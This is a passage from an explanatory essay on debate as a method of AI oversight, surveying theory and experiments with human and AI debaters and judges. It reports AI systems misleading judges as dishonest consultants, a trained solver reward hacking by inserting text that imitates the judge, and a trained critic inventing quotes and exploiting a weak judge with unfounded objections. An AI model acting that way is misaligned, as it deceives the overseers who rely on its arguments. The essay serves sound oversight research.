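For example, suppose the features are the fuses in a box, each equally likely to be intact or blown, and each debater may reveal three features. The question is whether the first three fuses are all intact, and they are. The judge's probability that they are starts at (½)³ = 1/8 and rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as the honest debater reveals them. The dishonest debater can only reveal irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the box. Truth always wins in this model if the answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal them all alone.

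Now suppose the question is whether all ten fuses in the box are intact, and again they are. The judge starts with a probability of 1/1,024 that all ten are intact, and the honest debater's three reveals raise it only to 1/128, less than 1%. The judge therefore decides that at least one fuse is blown, and the dishonest debater wins without revealing anything false.

Kovařík and Carey's judge errs here partly because it naively treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, as the fixed judge in the digit games does. If a fuse were blown, the debater arguing for a blown fuse could show it and win. A judge who noticed that this debater never did so would conclude that all ten fuses are intact. The argument about unused pixels also depends on the judge noticing what a debater chose not to reveal.

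Even a judge who pays attention to this can't answer some questions. Suppose the question is whether the number of intact fuses is even. As long as one fuse is unknown, the number could be even or odd, so the judge stays at 50% no matter what the debaters reveal about the others. Neither debater could have won by revealing one more fuse, so the judge learns nothing from their silence about a fuse.

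The dishonest debater can also stall in this model by revealing an unlikely problem, such as a disconnected main cable. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix, such as a backup cable. If there are enough such problems, the honest debater runs out of turns before getting to the fuses.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from reliable if its result depends heavily on who speaks last. In the 2018 digit game with four pixels, going second raised the honest player's win rate by 17 percentage points when the liar could switch digits, but by only 3 when the liar had to commit to one. This test can miss failures, though. In the example with ten fuses, the liar wins regardless of who goes first.

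The model also leaves out claims about several features at once, which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to debate's success. With such claims, the honest debater could say "all ten fuses are intact" and challenge the opponent to show a blown one, and the debate would end after two statements.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about how far such claims could take a debate. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³.

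If H answers questions alone, it can solve only problems that are easy for it. If one debater may propose a solution x, H only has to check it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Problems of this kind form the class NP. If an opponent may reply with an objection y, the first debater wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and 1 is a verdict for the first debater. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

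One such problem is predicting the state of a simulated physical system after a huge number of steps. The debaters can repeatedly halve the range of steps in dispute, as in the pixel-counting example. About 30 halvings reduce a disagreement about a billion steps to a single step, which the judge then runs. This works only if each step has one possible outcome, because rerunning a random step could give a different result.

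The theorem covers every possible lie, which no experiment can do, but it relies on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. The judge, H, never misunderstands a rule or gets tired, and can be chosen to suit each problem, whereas in practice we have to use the people we have. A person who is wrong about only one claim in a million might seem almost as good as H, but a perfect liar would try to make the debate end on that claim. The strong consultant in the digit games did something similar when it found the rare combinations of cells that the judge misread.

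Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of supervision should centre on learning, though it grants that it is tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge with polynomial time might still have to read a very long debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how many bits of the debate and the original question the judge must inspect. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that guarantees a correct verdict, no matter what the dishonest debater does.

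The question about an even number of intact fuses shows how this works. Suppose there are a million fuses and an odd number are intact, but one debater says the number is even. This debater has to write down, after each fuse, whether the count so far is odd or even. A list that starts correctly and ends with the wrong answer must contain a false step somewhere. The opponent points to that step. The judge then reads

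- the number of the step, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million
- the fuse at that step
- the entries before and after it.

The judge reads 23 bits in total, whereas a judge working alone would have to check all million fuses. The same method works for any calculation made up of s simple two-input operations, and the judge has to read about log₂ s + 3 bits.

No method could do much better, because the judge must read at least 20 bits. If a judge reads only 19, choosing each based on the previous ones, there are at most 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 places the judge might look. With a million fuses, the judge would never look at some of them, even though any one could change the answer.

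Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are essentially those in PSPACE. (The class is slightly larger because the judge may also use a fixed hint for each question length.) So if a debate with an efficient judge can settle a problem, another debate can settle it while the judge reads very little. In that second debate, one debater writes out the judge's reasoning step by step, so the judge only has to check the step the opponent disputes.

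They estimate that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. But their formula can give a larger number. If the judge's reasoning takes n³ operations, for example, the bound is log₂(10¹⁸) + 3, or about 63 queries, which is still far fewer than a million.

The measure counts only what the judge reads. One debater still has to write the million entries, and the opponent has to find the false one. The judge also has to know exactly which conclusion follows from the few bits they read, and human judges often don't. In the debates about hidden stories, some overlooked clear arguments even though they had the whole transcript. The problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as unsolved include debaters with limited computing power and questions that depend on human values.

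### When the debaters are not perfect

An opponent with limited computing power may be unable to find the false step, as in the obfuscated arguments from the physics debates. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem for arguments that small errors cannot overturn, but its guarantee holds only on average, and one side has to adapt to the other's strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules that remove both restrictions for the same kind of argument.

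Suppose one debater, Alice, makes the earlier argument that two thirds of the studies support a drug, where a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If her conclusion is false, her opponent, Bob, can pick one of her supporting studies at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false statement, even if he doesn't know which studies she is wrong about. If Alice had said that only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob object that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses.

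If Alice is right and has a sturdy enough argument, she wins by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob wins by following this procedure, whatever Alice does, provided they repeat the debate often enough. When each study's findings need a similar argument of their own, Bob's chance of finding the flaw shrinks with every round. If each round cuts that chance to a quarter, it is 1 in 1,024 after five rounds, and Bob needs about 4,700 repetitions of the debate for a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once.

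Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that treat human judgment as a black box can substantially reduce the number of human judgments needed. Under such rules, the debaters can learn what a person would decide about a claim but not how the person decides it. They conclude that debate can handle a wider class of problems only if its designers use some knowledge of how people judge.

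## Whether the results carry over to AI debaters

People who lie in these games have disadvantages that an AI system might not share. A language model can describe an invented dog about as quickly as a real one, and in a text chat it has no face or voice to give it away. It may also be more persuasive than any human player. But AI companies train their models to be honest, which may make the models worse at lying when an experimenter asks them to.

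Some of these differences would help a dishonest debater and others would hurt, so we can't predict from the human games alone how a dishonest AI debater would do. Researchers have since tested this with AI systems as the debaters.

### GPT-4 against the human debaters

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue about hidden stories under the same rules as their human debaters, again in front of human judges. Judge accuracy came out as follows:

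| Who argued | Debates | Consultancies | Honest consultants only | Dishonest consultants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

Adding an opponent improved judges' accuracy by ten percentage points when people argued, but made no detectable difference when GPT-4 did, at least partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued alone as a consultant, it convinced them of a false answer only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people, so an opponent would have had few successful lies to expose.

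Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying than when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to give good arguments for the other answer, could tell which side it was on. When it was honest, the judge found no lie but could never be sure there wasn't one. The percentages fit 33 correct verdicts out of 38 when it lied and 28 out of 38 when it was honest, so the gap could be due to chance.

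GPT-4 also debated badly. It quoted about 127 characters of new text from the story per round, compared with 362 for people, and 35% of its quoted text repeated earlier quotes. On average, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

These figures come from an early model and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how honesty training can distort an experiment. Someone who saw only the 80% might conclude that a single AI expert is safe to rely on, even though the experiment partly measured how bad that expert was at lying.

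The same problem arises in newer experiments. Carro and colleagues worried that their AI debaters, which had learned to be truthful, would end up arguing for the same position in different words. So they required each debater to argue consistently with a broader true or false view of the topic.

### Persuasive debaters and silent judges

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a clear advantage for debate with stories from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the experiment used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

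Judges were just as accurate when they only read the finished transcript as when they could comment or ask questions after each round. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

This is consistent with the debate about P and BPP, in which the honest side lost because nobody knew what the judge had misunderstood. The 2024 experiment used only questions that careful readers had found unambiguous, and its judges had practised for five weeks, so they probably had few misunderstandings to correct. Restricting what the judge can ask may therefore do little harm when the debate is about a clear question on a text.

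The researchers also measured how persuasive each AI debater was, using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the debater with the correct answer has a rating advantage of A points, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

An AI judge was right in 76% of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the copy with the correct answer. This advantage was larger when the debaters were more persuasive, so judges became more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

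The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out a flaw in the second result. The AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. If half the consultants are lying and a judge believes 90% of them either way, the judge is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time, so consultancy had little chance to work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a follow-up experiment with a better-calibrated judge. Training debaters to win still raised judge accuracy, by about four percentage points.

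### Human judges and newer debaters

The most recent results with human judges come from Carro and colleagues in October 2026. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater wrote three statements of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate about them and then chose again.

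Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each result depends on far fewer people. The debate percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards.

The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, since the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also happened to start lower than the consultancy group, which may have exaggerated its improvement. Debate's final figure was about nine points higher than consultancy's, but with groups this small, that lead could be chance.

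Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Across the debate experiment and a related one with group discussion, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident. When the researchers pooled several judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

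Unlike mirror life, COVID-19 is a subject people have strong views about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to act as judges. They assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, provided the arguments, and the judges could ask it questions during three rounds.

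Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy slightly lowered it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was about five points and not statistically significant. Debate improved sceptics' accuracy by seven points, as much as it did for the others. The gap was smaller for sceptics because consultancy helped them but misled people with mainstream beliefs.

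Rahman and colleagues' figures also show how much better AI systems had become at lying without an opponent. In 90 of the 230 sessions with a dishonest consultant, the judge already believed the false answer, and 73 of these judges kept it. In the other 140, the judge started out right, and 71 switched to the false answer. The consultants therefore won (73 + 71)/230 ≈ 63% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 two years earlier. Part of this difference comes from the questions, since judges in the earlier study had no prior opinion about the hidden stories. But about half of the judges who started out right in the later study still switched to the false answer.

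The experiments with human judges compare as follows:

| Experiment | Debaters | Could the debate judge ask questions? | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | GPT-4-Turbo | In some debates | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 70% | 60% |
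| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 58% | 49% |

Judge accuracy in debates ranges from 58% to 88%, but debate's lead over consultancy is nine or ten points in every case except GPT-4 in 2023. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because each lead is uncertain. Still, it fits Irving and Askell's expectation that comparisons between formats would carry over to AI better than the absolute figures.

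In all of these experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4. They knew that it was usually right, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of them had to read its arguments for both answers before they could talk to it freely. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. The human consultancies also suggested that an opponent adds less the more often the expert is right.

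### When the judge is also an AI system

Training can involve far more answers than people could judge, so AIs would probably have to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges, with mixed results. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate.

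In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a rule that predicts when an AI judge benefits from debate. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. Neither model had to lie. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

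In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one, often just summarising the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate. Checking the second means running some trial debates to see how the judge treats the critic's arguments.

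The judge's ability may matter more than the debaters'. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that AI debate judges did better as their general ability increased, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The questions came from a set about common misconceptions, and the debaters had not trained against these judges.

### Training debaters to win

A debater that has practised thousands of times against a particular judge is a harder test than a finished model following instructions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this test at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of a model, the solver, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, attacked it. A weaker model then judged eight times whether the final answer was right. If six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's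 reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). It began to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

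With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver stayed close to its peak accuracy of 74.7%. This compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45% of the gap between the two. Preventing the later decline matters more in practice, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the right answers are unknown.

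The critic is the closest equivalent to the dishonest debater in the human games. It gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, so if the solution is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. Early in training the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to. In trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

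Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic began inventing quotes from the solution and writing accusations in capital letters. Software that marks genuine quotes, like the software used in the debates about hidden stories, would have exposed the invented ones. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver's replies also became aggressive.

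In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes it wrote that it was supposed to answer wrongly. Training to win soon overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was about as high as usual. This supports Irving and colleagues' hope that a system will become honest if honesty wins, at least for a solver whose correct answers are easier to defend than false ones. But a single instruction is much easier to unlearn than a habit of deception from earlier training, and Kenton and colleagues left that case for future work.

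The critic's lies were more persistent. When the researchers told it to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors, and training did not correct this. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with unfounded objections. They now think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

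### Whether debate champions are still strong enough

All-human games need debaters who can stand in for a very persuasive AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any human still can, using 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they averaged almost nine years of experience. They voted on which policy issues to debate, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for changing people's minds.

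The champions moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a control condition did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the champions did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), so its effect was more than 50% larger. If champions are less persuasive than AI, the student debaters in the New York University experiment were probably not a good substitute for the strongest possible liar.

But Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion, not whether false claims succeeded, and their persuaders had no opponent, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. Their results suggest that the 40% success rate of lies in the human consultancies understates the danger of relying on a single AI expert.

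In a debate, the honest side would also be more persuasive, so the result depends on which side gains more. In the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, the honest side won more often when the debaters were more persuasive. But in the mathematics experiment, the critic gained more than the solver until the researchers limited the critic's words. The revealed evidence also matters, because a persuasive debater cannot change the wording of a genuine quote.

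### Which findings are likely to carry over

Human judges seem to make mistakes for much the same reasons when the debaters are AIs. In the GPT-4-Turbo debates, judges most often went wrong because the honest side argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. In consultancies, they most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotes out of a dishonest consultant. These were also the most common causes when the debaters and consultants were human. Replacing humans with AIs in these roles does not change the judge's attention or patience, so a rule that stops judges from ending a debate too early is worth keeping.

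The need for debaters to answer each other carries over less consistently. In the mathematics experiment, a reply from the solver helped only when the judge was too weak to check the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no difference with debaters that had not trained against the judge. Replies may matter most against opponents that have learned to bluff. Letting the judge ask questions has less evidence behind it. It did not measurably improve the accuracy of either the human judges of GPT-4-Turbo or Elasky and colleagues' AI judges. The strongest reason to allow it is still that the judge may have misunderstood the question being debated.

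Win rates do not carry over to AI debaters. An honest debater's 84% win rate against student debaters depends on the players, stories and judges involved, and even among AI experiments the rate varies by 30 percentage points.

The timing rules do not carry over either, because the time a person needs to invent a dog's tail is no guide to how long a language model needs. AI debaters may still give themselves away in other ways, as the solver did when it remarked on its instructions. A model that reasons before it answers might also take longer to lie, so it still makes sense to release both answers at the same time. But the limit that mattered most in AI training was on the length of the critic's arguments. It protected the judge, unlike the question limit in the single-pixel game, which protected the liar.

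### Why people should still play both sides

Human games are now a weaker tool than AI games for estimating how often honesty wins against a strong liar. AI debaters are faster and cheaper than people, and they can search for lies that no person would think of. Michael and colleagues thought that finding the best dishonest strategies might become practical only with capable AI debaters.

Human-played games are still useful for discovering how a liar might win. Barnes and Christiano's team found the trick of changing a word's meaning, and then the obfuscated argument, by playing the dishonest debater themselves. A person can also explain afterwards why they chose a particular lie and which objection they feared. A model can give an explanation, but it may not match what produced the lie.

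Human liars also have no training that makes them hold back when they are assigned the wrong answer. If an AI liar does worse than they do under the same rules, as GPT-4 did, the experimenter has reason to suspect that honesty training or poor instructions are making debate look safer than it is.

Mixed games, in which skilled people and AI systems each play both the honest and the dishonest side against both kinds of opponent, would make this comparison more exact. All games would use the same stories and typed answers. Suppose honest people beat human liars in 84% of games but AI liars in only 65%. The human liars would then have been too weak, and the original 84% would overstate how often honesty wins against stronger liars. If honest AI debaters beat those same AI liars 84% of the time, the honest side would have regained its advantage once both sides were equally skilled, as debate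 requires. If they also won only 65%, more skill would have helped the liars more than the honest debaters.
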